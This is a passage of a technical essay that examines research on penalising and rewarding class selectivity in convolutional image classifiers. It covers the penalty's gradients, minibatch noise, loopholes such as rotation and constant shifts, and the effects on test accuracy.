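The gradient of SI shows what the penalty does to a unit. Write $a$ for the mean response to the preferred class and $b$ for the mean over the other classes, and ignore the tiny constant in the denominator. Then $SI = (a-b)/(a+b)$, and the quotient rule gives

$$\frac{\partial SI}{\partial a} = \frac{(a+b)-(a-b)}{(a+b)^2} = \frac{2b}{(a+b)^2}$$

$$\frac{\partial SI}{\partial b} = \frac{-(a+b)-(a-b)}{(a+b)^2} = \frac{-2a}{(a+b)^2}$$

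For a unit with a preferred-class response of $a = 3$ and a mean response to the other classes of $b = 1$, the derivatives of the selectivity index (SI) with respect to $a$ and $b$ are 0.125 and −0.375. A small rise in $b$ therefore lowers SI three times as much as an equally small fall in $a$. This ratio is always $a/b$, so the more selective the unit, the more the penalty pushes towards raising the other responses rather than lowering the preferred one.

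That comparison groups the other classes together. With ten classes, the −0.375 is split among the nine others, or about −0.042 each. The penalty therefore pushes hardest on each picture of the preferred class, but there are nine times as many pictures of the other classes. It also raises the means of all the other classes equally, including any that is just below the preferred class's mean. If that class overtakes the preferred one, it becomes the preferred class and the penalty starts to lower its mean.

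Multiplying all of a unit's responses by the same number leaves SI unchanged, so a network can't reduce the penalty just by shrinking its activations, unless they become so small that they are comparable to the constant in the denominator, 0.0000001. The penalty's push also doesn't fade as a unit approaches zero selectivity. The sizes of the two gradients always add up to $2/(a+b)$, which is 0.5 for means of 3 and 1 and also for means of 2 and 2. Weight decay, by contrast, pulls less on a weight as the weight shrinks. The steady push helps explain how strong penalties can bring the average SI so close to zero.

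The penalty doesn't affect a perfectly selective unit, the kind that most resembles a grandmother cell. If a unit responds only to cats, then $b = 0$ and the gradient with respect to $a$ is zero, since lowering the response to cats from 3 to 2 leaves SI at 1. The gradient with respect to $b$ isn't zero, but it has no effect either. The unit's input to ReLU is well below zero on pictures of other classes, so a small change in the weights leaves its output at zero.

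This gap probably matters little in practice. Training starts from random weights, when few units are likely to be silent for all classes but one, and the penalty acts long before a unit becomes that selective. Leavitt and Morcos also found that almost all units in an ordinary ResNet18 respond at least a little to almost every picture. One active position in a feature map is enough for the training algorithm to adjust the unit.

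### Estimating selectivity from a minibatch

The penalty uses an SI computed from at most a few thousand pictures, so the class means are noisy. This noise raises SI, because SI is based on the class with the highest mean. Even when a unit has no class preference, one of its many class means will be high by chance, which gives the unit a positive score.

The size of this effect is easy to estimate, although Leavitt and Morcos don't do so. They trained ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet with minibatches of 4,096 pictures, or about 20 for each of the 200 classes. Suppose that a unit responds equally to all classes on average, and that the standard deviation of its response from picture to picture equals its mean. The average of 20 pictures then has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{20}$, or 22% of the mean. If the class averages roughly follow a normal distribution, the highest of 200 lies about 2.75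 standard deviations above the centre, which is 61% above the mean. The unit's SI is then about

$$\frac{1.61 - 1}{1.61 + 1} \approx 0.23$$

So a unit with no preference would score 0.23, or slightly more because a random minibatch has more pictures of some classes than others. The table gives the same rough estimate for the other experiments and for the larger picture sets used to measure SI in the papers during or after training.

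| Network and dataset | Pictures per class in a minibatch | SI of a unit with no preference, in a minibatch | Same unit, on the test or validation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 and VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 26 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 20 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| ResNet50, Tiny ImageNet | 7 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.26 | depends on how absent classes count | 0.19 |

Real feature maps may vary less than this, because averaging over positions smooths their responses. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the figure for ResNet18 falls from 0.23 to 0.13.

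Because of this noise, the penalty also discourages variation in a unit's response that is unrelated to class. If a unit has no class preference, the class with the highest average response changes from one minibatch to the next, so training can't lower the unit's score by weakening a particular preference. It can lower the score only by making the unit's response vary less from picture to picture, relative to its mean. This reduced variation may partly explain a fall in SI and any accompanying effect on accuracy.

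Noise also inflates the reported results for Tiny ImageNet, because the test set has only 50 images per class. Some of the ordinary ResNet18's 0.35 could be noise. Noise affects the CIFAR-10 results much less, because that test set has 1,000 images per class.

### Too many classes for one minibatch

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, describe applying the penalty to datasets with many classes as an open problem. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* nevertheless applied it to ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, using minibatches of 256 images. A random minibatch of that size contains about 226 of the classes on average, and nearly 200 of those appear only once.

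The SI formula uses a mean for every class, but the other 774 classes have no pictures. Computing their means directly would require dividing by zero, which would produce an undefined value and break the training. The code could instead leave these classes out and average over those present, which gives the unit with no preference an SI of roughly 0.6. It could also count their means as zero, but this makes $b$ much too small and gives the unit an SI of roughly 0.9.

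The ImageNet paper's definition of the penalty has no rule for absent classes. Leavitt and Morcos link to the code they used for the basic ResNet20 and for comparing representations, but not for the penalty. No public code appears to show how the penalty handles absent classes.

Whichever rule the ImageNet experiments used, the penalty there can't have targeted class selectivity exactly. When most classes have one picture each, a unit's "preferred class" is usually the class of the picture that activates it most. The penalty then lowers the unit's highest single response relative to its average response, whatever caused the high response. This still reduces class selectivity, because a unit that responds strongly to one class tends to have its highest responses there. The paper computed its reported SI values on 50,000 validation pictures, 50 per class, and on this much better measure the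 penalty did suppress selectivity. But the penalty is less precise on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10 and probably affects more than class selectivity.

### Moving selectivity off the units

SI is measured for each unit separately, but the next layer computes weighted sums of many units. A network could therefore keep a class-selective signal by spreading it over several units, so that none of them has a high SI but a weighted sum of them does. Leavitt and Morcos call this rotating selectivity "off of unit-aligned axes".

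In a ten-class problem, for example, one unit might respond only to cats while a second gives the same response to everything. Rotating the two units' axes by 45 degrees produces two new units that carry the same information.

| | Response to cats | Response to every other class | SI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original unit 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 1 |
| Original unit 2 | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 |
| New unit 1 | 6 | 5 | 0.09 |
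| New unit 2 | 4 | 5 | 0.01 |
| New unit 1 minus new unit 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The average SI of the two units drops from 0.5 to 0.05. But a unit in the next layer with weights of 1 and −1 still responds only to cats. If the penalty only caused rotations like this one, a low average SI would be very weak evidence about whether networks need class-selective signals. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this in two ways.

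#### Comparing networks while ignoring rotation

The first check uses canonical correlation analysis (CCA), a statistical method from the 1930s for comparing two sets of measurements. Suppose that two networks process the same pictures, and that $L_1$ and $L_2$ are tables of the activations in one layer of each, with a row for every unit and a column for every picture. CCA looks for a weighted sum of the units in the first network and a weighted sum of the units in the second that rise and fall together as closely as possible. It chooses the weights $w$ and $s$ to maximise the correlation

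$$\frac{\langle w^T L_1,\; s^T L_2 \rangle}{\lVert w^T L_1 \rVert \, \lVert s^T L_2 \rVert}$$

It then finds further pairs of weighted sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Leavitt and Morcos used a version that gives more weight to the directions that matter more in the layer, and turned the result into a distance. The distance is zero if some combination of rotating, stretching and adding constants turns one layer into the other without losing information (an invertible affine transformation). In the example, the distance between the original pair of units and the new pair is zero.

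Two networks trained identically from different random starting weights never match perfectly. So the team trained 20 networks for each value of α and measured the distance between every pair, which gave 190 baseline distances. They then compared each of the 20 penalised networks with each of 20 ordinary ones, for another 400 distances. If the penalty only rotated the representation, these distances should be about as large as the baseline ones.

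They were larger, and the difference grew in both networks as the penalty became stronger. It was statistically significant for every penalty tested in ResNet20 and for all but the weakest, α = −0.1, in ResNet18.

This rules out rotation as the only change. It doesn't show that the other change is a loss of selectivity, because CCA compares whole representations without using class labels. A network could both rotate its selectivity away from individual units and change in some unrelated way. It would also help to know the distances among ordinary networks. If ordinary networks differ more from one another than penalised networks do, that would explain some of the gap.

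The second paper gives further evidence that the representation changed in more than its orientation. Leavitt and Morcos measured each layer's dimensionality as the number of directions needed to account for 95% of the variance in its activations. This number is one if all the units rise and fall together, and large if they vary independently. Networks with lower SI had higher dimensionality, in the early layers of ResNet18 and throughout ResNet20. Rotating the axes or adding a constant to each unit doesn't change this number. A measure that also allows for curved structure in the data gave similar results.

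#### Searching for the most selective directions

The second check looks for the hidden selectivity itself. For each layer, Leavitt and Morcos put the activations on the validation pictures into a table $A$, this time with a row for each picture and a column for each unit. They then searched for a square matrix $W$ that minimises

$$1 - SI(AW) \quad \text{subject to} \quad W^T W = I$$

Multiplying by $W$ replaces the units with an equal number of weighted sums, and $SI(AW)$ is their average SI. The condition on the right makes $W$ orthonormal, so the directions that define these sums are at right angles to one another. Without it, the best solution would make every direction a copy of the most selective one. The search ran for up to 3,500 steps. Leavitt and Morcos then used the resulting $W$ to measure SI on the test pictures, so that directions that looked selective only by chance on the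 validation pictures wouldn't inflate the score.

In the example with the cat unit, this search should rotate the axes back and recover the direction with an SI of 1. In both ResNet18 and ResNet20, the highest achievable SI, averaged over the network, fell as the penalty grew. It should have stayed about the same if the networks had only moved selectivity from single units into combinations of units. This is more direct evidence than the CCA comparison because the search measures selectivity itself.

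Two results were less encouraging. First, the best achievable SI was always higher than the average SI of the units. Leavitt and Morcos expected this, since the search can choose the most favourable directions, but it means some selectivity is available off-axis. Second, and more importantly, the best achievable SI in the last two convolutional layers was very similar for all penalties. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that closeness to the output may weaken the penalty's effect.

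There is good reason to expect that the network may rotate its selectivity away from single units in the last layers. The output layer computes one weighted sum of the last hidden layer for each class, and that sum has to be higher for inputs from its own class than for others. A network that classifies well must therefore have class-selective directions just before the output, whether or not any single unit lines up with them. A low SI in these layers mostly shows that single units don't need to be selective. In earlier layers, there is better evidence that the penalty reduces selectivity in general, not just in single units.

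The search doesn't quite support Leavitt and Morcos's conclusion that the penalty lowers selectivity "across all basis sets", meaning whichever directions one chooses. A step-by-step search can get stuck at a solution that isn't the best one, so the true maximum could be higher than the result they call an upper bound. The search also maximises an average, which can be low even when a few directions are very selective. In a layer of 64 units, ten directions could perfectly detect the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and the average would still be only about 0.2 if the other 54 scored 0.05.

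The plotted values are also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The ResNet18 graph's scale ends at 0.2, but the ordinary ResNet18 has an average single-unit SI of 0.35 according to the text. The downward trend is probably reliable, but the size of the gap between the units and the best directions is less certain.

### Adding a constant to every response

SI depends on the ratio between two means, so it also falls when a unit's responses all rise by the same amount. This needs no rotation and no cooperation between units. Take the unit with means of 3 and 1:

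| Constant added | Preferred class | Other classes | Difference | SI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 13 | 11 | 2 | 0.083 |
| 100 | 103 | 101 | 2 | 0.01 |

Adding a constant of 10 to the unit's activations reduces its SI by a factor of six, although the unit separates the classes exactly as well as before. The next layer can cancel the constant by subtracting it.

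Networks with batch normalisation can make this change easily. After standardising a feature map, batch normalisation adds a learned constant to it, and a larger constant raises the map's responses to all pictures. The batch normalisation in the next layer subtracts the mean of its own inputs, which removes most of the effect.

The penalty's gradient also points this way. Raising $a$ and $b$ together changes SI at the rate

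$$\frac{\partial SI}{\partial a} + \frac{\partial SI}{\partial b} = \frac{-2(a-b)}{(a+b)^2}$$

which is −0.25 for means of 3 and 1. That is two-thirds of the effect of raising only the other responses. To raise only those, the network has to learn new filters that respond to other classes, whereas one learned constant per feature map is enough to raise everything.

Because the constant is added before ReLU, raising it also lets through weak responses that ReLU had set to zero. If it rises far enough, the unit's output never reaches zero and ReLU has no effect. Networks need ReLU or something like it, because a stack of layers that only compute weighted sums can do no more than a single such layer. Large constants might therefore hurt classification, and weight decay could also discourage them, depending on how the training applies it. But SI falls quickly with small constants, so a moderate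 increase could still be worthwhile.

The reported SI values suggest that strongly penalised units vary little compared with their mean. On the CIFAR-10 test set, sampling noise alone gives a unit an SI of about 0.026 if its standard deviation equals its mean, and this value falls roughly in proportion to the standard deviation. The average SI of 0.003 in ResNet20 at α = −30 would therefore require a typical standard deviation of at most about 11% of the mean. Either a large constant added to a unit's activation or a real loss of variation would produce such a low ratio. Dead units, which score 0, could also lower the average. At α = −1, the average SI of 0.07 is well above the level expected from noise, so it doesn't indicate that units vary little compared with their mean.

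### How well do the controls rule this out?

Leavitt and Morcos don't discuss a constant shift as a way around the penalty, but several of their checks bear on it.

Precision fell along with SI. It depends only on the order of the pictures, so adding the same amount to every response doesn't change it. Such a shift doesn't change mutual information either, which also fell as the penalty grew stronger, in both ResNet18 and ResNet20. A shift therefore can't fully explain the fall in SI, and single units in penalised networks carry less information about class. Leavitt and Morcos are cautious about the mutual information result because earlier work found no clear relationship between mutual information, SI and a unit's importance.

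Adding constants or applying a rotation doesn't change the CCA distances or the dimensionality count. Both measures changed with the penalty, so they also show that the penalty did something other than add constants, though not that the change involved selectivity.

The search for selective directions comes closest to directly testing whether a network lowered its SI only by adding constants. Weighted sums can be negative, which SI doesn't allow, so Leavitt and Morcos subtracted the lowest value of each new direction before computing its SI. This removes any constant. The search could also have kept the original units as its directions, so a network that had only added constants should still have reached a high score. Instead, the best score fell as the penalty grew.

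Subtracting the lowest response is an imperfect correction because it depends on a single picture. Suppose a shifted unit has class means of 13 and 11. If its lowest response to any picture is 10, subtracting it restores the original means of 3 and 1 and an SI of 0.5. If one unusual picture gives a response of 5, subtracting that instead leaves means of 8 and 6, and the SI is only 0.14.

The subtraction also makes the gap between the best directions and the single units harder to interpret. The search may have scored higher because it found off-axis selectivity, or only because it removed constants that the single-unit scores still included. Measuring the SI of the original units after the same subtraction would distinguish these explanations. Leavitt and Morcos computed SI this way in networks with leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of setting them to zero, but they were studying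 a reward for selectivity. No later study up to 2026 appears to have made the measurement for penalised networks. On the current evidence, a constant shift doesn't explain all of the fall in SI, but how much it does explain is unknown.

Another way to close the loophole is to penalise something that a constant can't change. Leavitt and Morcos trained a separate set of networks with a penalty on d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), a measure of how well a unit separates its preferred class from the others:

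$$d' = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sigma^2_{max} + \sigma^2_{-max}\right)}}$$

d′ has the same numerator as SI, but its denominator uses the variance of the responses ($\sigma^2$) instead of the means. With means of 3 and 1 and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, d′ is 2, and it is still 2 when the means are 13 and 11. The two measures usually rank units similarly by selectivity, with a rank correlation of 0.83 in ResNet18 and 0.90 in ResNet20.

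The penalty lowered d′ as intended, and classification accuracy fell only modestly. Because adding a constant to a unit's activations doesn't change d′, this result supports the claim that networks can do without strongly selective units. But penalising d′ didn't improve ResNet18's accuracy as penalising SI did. That improvement could have come from lower selectivity or from another effect of the SI penalty, such as larger constants in the activations.

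A network can also evade a penalty on d′ by making a unit's responses vary more within each class. If the standard deviation in the example rises from 1 to 4, d′ drops from 2 to 0.5. The network keeps the class information if a second unit carries the same variation without the class signal, because the next layer can subtract one unit's response from the other's. Leavitt and Morcos similarly suggest that unselective units could help a network classify because correlations between units may make the classes easier to tell apart, and they cite evidence that this happens in the brain. They report searching for off-axis selectivity only in networks trained with the penalty on SI, so it is unclear how much class information the networks trained against d′ kept in combinations of units.

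## Does training against selectivity raise or lower test accuracy?

The effect on test accuracy depends on the network and the dataset. Leavitt and Morcos applied the penalty throughout training. At moderate strengths, it raised test accuracy in both networks they trained on Tiny ImageNet, but in neither of the networks they trained on CIFAR-10.

### Results for four networks

The accuracies are averages over 20 networks for each value of α, or five in the case of ResNet50.

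| Network and dataset | Change in average SI | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.22 (α = −1) | Up from 51.57% to 53.60% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.12 (α = −3) | No clear change |
| ResNet50, Tiny ImageNet | Lower (α no stronger than −1) | Up by more than 1 point at best |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Cut about 2.5-fold | No change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Cut about 20-fold | Down about 2 points |
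| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Cut 5-fold | Down 0.5 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Cut 10-fold, to 0.03 | Down about 1 point |

ResNet18's accuracy improved at every value of α tested between −0.1 and −2.5, and the uncertainty on each average was below 0.2 points. At the best setting, the network classified about 200 more of the 10,000 test pictures correctly. Beyond α = −3.5, where the average SI was 0.10, stronger penalties increasingly hurt accuracy.

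In ResNet20, test accuracy first dropped by a statistically significant amount at α = −1, where SI had fallen from 0.22 to 0.07. Leavitt and Morcos infer that the network learns more than three times the selectivity it needs for maximum accuracy. But accuracy had already dropped at that point, so their other estimate, about 2.5 times, is better supported.

VGG16 lost a little accuracy even at α = −0.1. Leavitt and Morcos suggest this may be because it's naturally more selective than ResNet20, with an average SI of 0.35. But ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet also starts at 0.35 and gained accuracy, so the starting level alone doesn't predict the penalty's effect.

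### Penalising only some layers

Leavitt and Morcos also penalised selectivity in only the first three layers or only the last three. In ResNet18, penalising it in the first three layers improved accuracy. Penalising it in the last three improved accuracy by less than half a percentage point at best, at α = −0.2, and there was no gain by α = −0.4. In ResNet20, the penalty had little or no effect in the first three layers and lowered accuracy in the last three. They conclude that selectivity is less necessary, or more harmful, in early layers than in late ones. This makes sense because the output layer needs class-selective directions in the layers just before it.

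The values of α for the restricted penalty may not be comparable with those for the full penalty. If the restricted version averages SI over three layers instead of all 17, each of the three gets nearly six times its usual weight. An α of −0.2 would then penalize selectivity in each of those layers about as strongly as −1.1 does in the full penalty.

Leavitt and Morcos say that the restricted penalties replicated much of the full effect on accuracy. That seems overstated for ResNet18. The graph for the first three layers ends at about 52%, while accuracy under the full penalty reached 53.6%. Neither restricted penalty covered the 11 middle layers, so much of the gain may come from penalising those layers, or from penalising many layers at once.

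### Training time

The penalty can also slow training. Leavitt and Morcos counted the epochs (passes through the training images) a network needed to reach 95% of its maximum test accuracy. For ResNet20, the median was 45, and penalties up to α = −2 made no clear difference. For ResNet18, the median was 35 with no penalty and as high as 51 for α between −2 and 1, where positive values reward selectivity. Outside these ranges, training took more than 1.5 times as long or varied a lot from run to run.

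The ResNet18 numbers probably reflect the training schedule. The learning rate fell by a factor of 10 at epoch 35 and again at epoch 50, and accuracy often jumps after such a drop. The slower networks may have needed the second drop to reach 95%, in which case the delay would differ under another schedule.

### Constant penalties on ImageNet

*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* appears to be the only later study that reused the penalty. In its ResNet-50 experiments, a penalty of α = −1 from the start of training made little difference after 20 epochs. At −5, networks did worse than when the penalty began at epoch 5, and at −10 and −20 they did much worse. At −20, the network still hadn't caught up after 60 epochs. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 also did worse with a penalty of −20 from the start than with the delayed penalty.

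The study reports no gain from any constant penalty, which is limited evidence against a general benefit. The comparisons ran for 20 epochs, while a full training run lasted 90, so they could have missed a late gain from a mild penalty. The minibatches also contained few pictures per class, which makes the penalty target class selectivity less precisely.

### "Neither necessary nor sufficient"

Leavitt and Morcos conclude that class selectivity in single units is neither necessary nor sufficient for convolutional networks to perform well, and can sometimes impair their performance. The evidence is much stronger for some of these three claims than for others.

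ResNet20 reached the same accuracy with 2.5 times less selectivity, which is good evidence that its usual amount isn't necessary for that accuracy. The evidence that no selectivity is necessary is weaker, because accuracy fell by about two points as SI approached zero. The ordinary network classified roughly 90% of the pictures correctly, so this drop means about a fifth more mistakes. A few units could also remain selective despite a low average, and the last layers kept selective directions whatever the penalty.

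Units can also be made unselective without a penalty, by changing the network after training. In *On the Statistical and Information-Theoretic Characteristics of Deep Network Representations*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2018) trained a network on MNIST, then replaced each unit in one layer with a sum over the whole layer, in which the unit's own activation had a random weight between 0 and 1. They tried 100 sets of random weights, picked one and adjusted the output layer to fit. The error rate rose from 2.54% to 2.76%. They didn't measure SI, but the new units probably had low selectivity, because units that all add up the same layer must respond very similarly. The output layer could still use the small differences between them.

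"Sufficient" is an odd word for the second claim. Taken literally, it would mean that any network with selective units classifies well, which is false because the output layer could have random weights. The experiments with positive α tested whether more selectivity improves accuracy, and it didn't.

The third claim, that ordinary levels of selectivity can limit a network's accuracy, depends on the gains on Tiny ImageNet. Leavitt and Morcos reasoned that reducing selectivity should raise accuracy if selectivity harms generalisation, lower it if networks need selectivity, and leave it unchanged if selectivity is irrelevant. This reasoning holds only if the penalty changes nothing else that affects accuracy. The penalty almost certainly does change something else, since it also discourages variation unrelated to class.

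### How strong is the evidence for a gain?

The gain is real, but the comparison favours the penalty, because Leavitt and Morcos tried more than a dozen penalty strengths on ResNet18 and only one strength of weight decay, 0.0001. They report no comparison with dropout or label smoothing, which trains a network to be slightly less than fully confident in the correct class. A baseline of 51.57% leaves plenty of room for improvement, and better-tuned standard methods might have produced the same two-point gain.

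They don't report training accuracy either, so it is unclear whether the penalty reduced overfitting. If it did, the gap between training and test accuracy should have narrowed. If the penalty instead helped the network learn faster or find a better solution, training accuracy should have risen too.

The ordinary ResNet18 may have been undertrained, because it received few weight updates. It learned from 90,000 images in minibatches of 4,096, which makes 22 updates per epoch and about 2,000 over the whole run. ResNet50 used smaller minibatches and got about 5,800 updates, and the CIFAR-10 networks got about 35,000. The accuracy gain was largest in ResNet18, smaller in ResNet50 and absent in the CIFAR-10 networks, so it shrank as the number of updates rose. But four cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the datasets also differ in difficulty and number of classes. No network has results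 on both datasets, so the effect of these differences can't be separated from the effect of the number of updates.

### A general effect of regularisation

The penalty may simply have helped in the way that many added loss terms do. Choi and colleagues compared eleven regularisation methods with an unregularised baseline on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, varying the amount of data, the layer width and the training algorithm. No method was consistently best, but on CIFAR-10 the best of the eleven always reduced the error rate, by 1.9 to 6 points. A two-point gain from one well-chosen penalty is therefore unremarkable.

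One method penalises the variance of each unit's activation, regardless of class. With the standard CIFAR-10 settings, it reduced the error rate from 26.6% to 21.4%. The selectivity penalty also pushes units' activations to vary less, so it may have helped for the same reason.

The other method penalises the size of activations, which makes many of them zero. It reduced the error rate further, to 20.6%. In an MNIST network, it typically made units very selective, with each active for only one or two classes. If it did the same on CIFAR-10, which Choi and colleagues don't show, accuracy rose along with selectivity.

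The penalty on d′ did not improve ResNet18's accuracy, which also suggests that selective units were not limiting it. If they had been, this penalty should probably have helped too.

### Less reliance on single units

The penalty may also stop networks from depending heavily on a few units. DeepMind (2018) noted, in a summary of ablation work by Morcos and colleagues, that networks that generalise well rely less on single directions. Spreading class information over more units might therefore improve test accuracy.

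It is plausible that networks penalised for selectivity withstand the loss of units better, but this is untested because Leavitt and Morcos report no ablation experiments on them. Ablation work has also found that a unit's selectivity is a poor predictor of how much the network depends on it, so lowering selectivity needn't lower dependence.

### Mixed selectivity

A third explanation comes from neuroscience. Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex, a brain region involved in planning and decisions, respond to combinations of things instead of to one thing. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* credits Rigotti and colleagues (2013) with calling this "mixed selectivity". The useful kind is non-linear, meaning the response to a combination isn't just the sum of the responses to its parts.

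Suppose an animal must respond to red circles and blue squares, but not to blue circles or red squares. One neuron, $r$, is active for anything red, and another, $s$, for any square. A third, $rs$, is active only for red squares.

| Picture | $r$ | $s$ | $rs$ | $r + s - 2rs$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue circle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red circle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue square | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red square | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

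The weighted sum in the last column solves the task, but no weighted sum of $r$ and $s$ alone can. A blue circle gives a total of zero, so the threshold for responding can't be negative. The weights on $r$ and $s$ must each exceed that threshold, so their total for a red square exceeds it too. A neuron that computed $r + s$ wouldn't help, because a weighted sum can already do that.

The mixed neuron adds a dimension to the activity because no weighted sum of the other two neurons reproduces its response. According to *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes*, such high-dimensional activity allows a simple readout, such as a linear classifier, to extract complex patterns. The output layer of an image classifier is also a linear classifier. In the second paper by Leavitt and Morcos, networks with lower SI had higher dimensionality,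 as this explanation would predict. The same explanation might account for why only the Tiny ImageNet networks gained accuracy, since separating 200 classes takes more dimensions than separating ten.

But the penalty doesn't specifically favour mixed selectivity. A unit that responds equally to every picture also has an SI of zero, and it adds nothing to the dimensionality. High dimensionality also isn't always good for generalisation. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* found that prefrontal activity went from high-dimensional to low-dimensional as animals learned a complex task over several days. The selectivity of single cells changed from random and mixed to minimal and structured, and the structured activity helped the animals apply the rule to new stimuli. Applying a rule to new stimuli is harder than recognising new pictures of familiar classes, so the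 finding is only loosely comparable to test accuracy. It is still a good reason not to assume that mixed selectivity improves generalisation.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

A useful control would be to shuffle the class labels in each minibatch before computing SI, while keeping the true labels in the cross-entropy. The shuffled penalty would have the same formula and sampling noise as the real one but no connection to class, and would mostly reduce variation between images. Its strength would need adjusting so that both penalties reduce this variation by the same amount.

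Two penalties from *Utilizing Class Information for Deep Network Representation Shaping* (Choi and Rhee, 2018) could serve as further controls. One penalizes a unit's variance over all pictures, and the other penalizes its variance within each class. The within-class penalty makes a unit respond more consistently to pictures of the same class without directly discouraging differences between classes.

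| Possible cause of the gain | Effect of the shuffled penalty | Other evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Regularisation in general | Helps about as much as the real penalty | The gain shrinks when the baseline has well-tuned weight decay and label smoothing |
| Lower class selectivity itself | Helps much less | Other measures that lower selectivity, such as a penalty on d′, also help |
| Less reliance on single units | Helps only if it also makes networks more robust to ablation | The networks that withstand ablation best gain the most |
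| Mixed selectivity | Helps only if it also raises dimensionality | The gain grows with the number of classes |

The experiment should train the same network on both datasets, and on subsets of Tiny ImageNet with fewer classes. It should also include longer runs and record training accuracy, to check whether the penalty only compensates for too few updates. All of this would take little compute, because the networks are small by 2026 standards. On the existing evidence, general regularisation is the most likely explanation for the accuracy gain, mainly because the d′ penalty gave no gain and many unrelated penalties do.

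### Replications and later uses

No one appears to have replicated the Tiny ImageNet gain. In a 2020 summary of the work, Meta AI was optimistic that regularising against selectivity could lead to practical applications, but there is no sign that it has. The 2023 ImageNet study seems to be the only later use of the penalty, and no one appears to have tried it on transformers, language or audio.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) cites the finding as showing that impeding selectivity can even improve performance, under a heading which states that selectivity isn't necessary for better performance. The passage doesn't mention that the improvement occurred on only one dataset.

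Recent work on transformers measures selectivity without training against it. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) studies "Rosetta neurons", which have close counterparts in other networks. In samples from the language model Pythia-6.9B and from a vision transformer, these neurons looked more selective than others in the same layers, and many of the other neurons responded to unrelated things. Without an intervention such as the penalty, this comparison can't show whether the networks would be less accurate without their selectivity, though neurons that several networks learn independently might be expected to matter.

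## What happens when networks are trained to be more selective?

A positive α turns the selectivity penalty into a reward, so the loss falls as the average SI rises. Leavitt and Morcos expected the reward to help or make no difference, since selective units are so common in brains and trained networks. Instead, it lowered test accuracy in every network they tried. Yet other researchers have trained networks to have class-specific units, usually to make the networks easier to explain, and lost little or no accuracy.

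### Rewarding selectivity throughout training

The smallest reward for selectivity tested, α = 0.1, reduced accuracy by a statistically significant amount in ResNet18, ResNet20 and VGG16. In ResNet18, accuracy dropped from 51.57% to about 25% at α = 5. It fell faster in ResNet20 than in ResNet18, and a little more slowly in VGG16 than in ResNet20. At a strength of 2, ResNet18 was about 6 percentage points more accurate with a penalty on selectivity than with a reward.

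The collapse at α = 5 is unsurprising. At that strength, raising the average SI by 0.4 offsets a cross-entropy increase of 2, which is equivalent to a roughly sevenfold drop in the probability the network assigns to the correct class. If selectivity and accuracy conflict at all, training with such a large reward will reduce accuracy.

The drop at α = 0.1 is more informative because the incentive to be selective is small. Raising the average SI from 0.35 to the maximum of 1 would reduce the loss by only 0.065, about as much as raising the probability of the correct class from 0.47 to 0.50. Leavitt and Morcos conclude that trained networks sit at the edge of a "performance cliff", with about as much selectivity as they can have without losing accuracy. This fits ResNet20 better than ResNet18. A moderate penalty on selectivity improved ResNet18's accuracy, so it was already more selective than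 was best for accuracy.

Rewarding selectivity in only the first three layers or only the last three also hurt both ResNets immediately. The result for the last three layers surprised Leavitt and Morcos, because the output layer that follows them has to be class-selective.

The reward reverses the penalty's gradient, so it pushes harder to suppress a unit's responses to other classes than to strengthen its response to the preferred one. It also encourages erratic responses, because training computes SI from a minibatch. A unit that responds to only one picture in the minibatch has an SI of 1, even if it doesn't respond to other pictures of that class.

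### Dead units

The reward might have hurt accuracy simply by killing units, which effectively makes the network smaller. In ResNet20, stronger rewards produced more dead units. ReLU passes no gradient back when its input is negative, so training can't revive a unit once its input is negative for every picture.

Dead units also distorted the measurements. Their SI is 0, so the average SI stopped rising consistently with α at high rewards. When Leavitt and Morcos left the dead units out of the average, the relationship became more regular.

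To test whether dead units caused the loss of accuracy, they retrained ResNet20 with leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small slope so that some gradient always gets through. This eliminated dead units at every slope tested. The largest slope improved accuracy slightly under strong rewards, but accuracy still collapsed as α increased. ResNet18 also lost accuracy, even though it never had a problem with dead units.

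The leaky ReLU experiment also shows that the loss of weak responses can't fully explain the drop in accuracy. Subtracting a constant from a unit's responses raises its SI, just as adding one lowers it. If the constant is large enough, ordinary ReLU turns weak responses into zeros and destroys the information in them. Accuracy also fell with leaky ReLU, which keeps that information because each output corresponds to exactly one input. In these networks, Leavitt and Morcos also subtracted each unit's lowest activation before computing SI, so a constant shift no longer changed the score.

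### Silent units

The reward might also have produced units that respond to only a few pictures. Such units can have a high SI but are of little use to the network. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by counting how many pictures produced any activation in each unit.

In ResNet18, the share of units that were silent for at least half of the pictures exceeded 10% only at α = 10 and above. Accuracy had already fallen by more than 4 points at much lower values of α. ResNet20 developed more silent units, but at α = 0.7 most of its units still responded to over 80% of pictures, and accuracy had already fallen by 5 points.

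This rules out complete silence as the main cause, but units could still be nearly silent. An activation of 0.01 counts the same as one of 10, and a whole feature map counts as active if a single position is active. A unit that responds to every picture can still have an SI of 0.9 if its activation averages 1 for cats and 0.05 for every other class. Comparing the sizes of the responses would be a better test.

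### Interpretable convolutional networks

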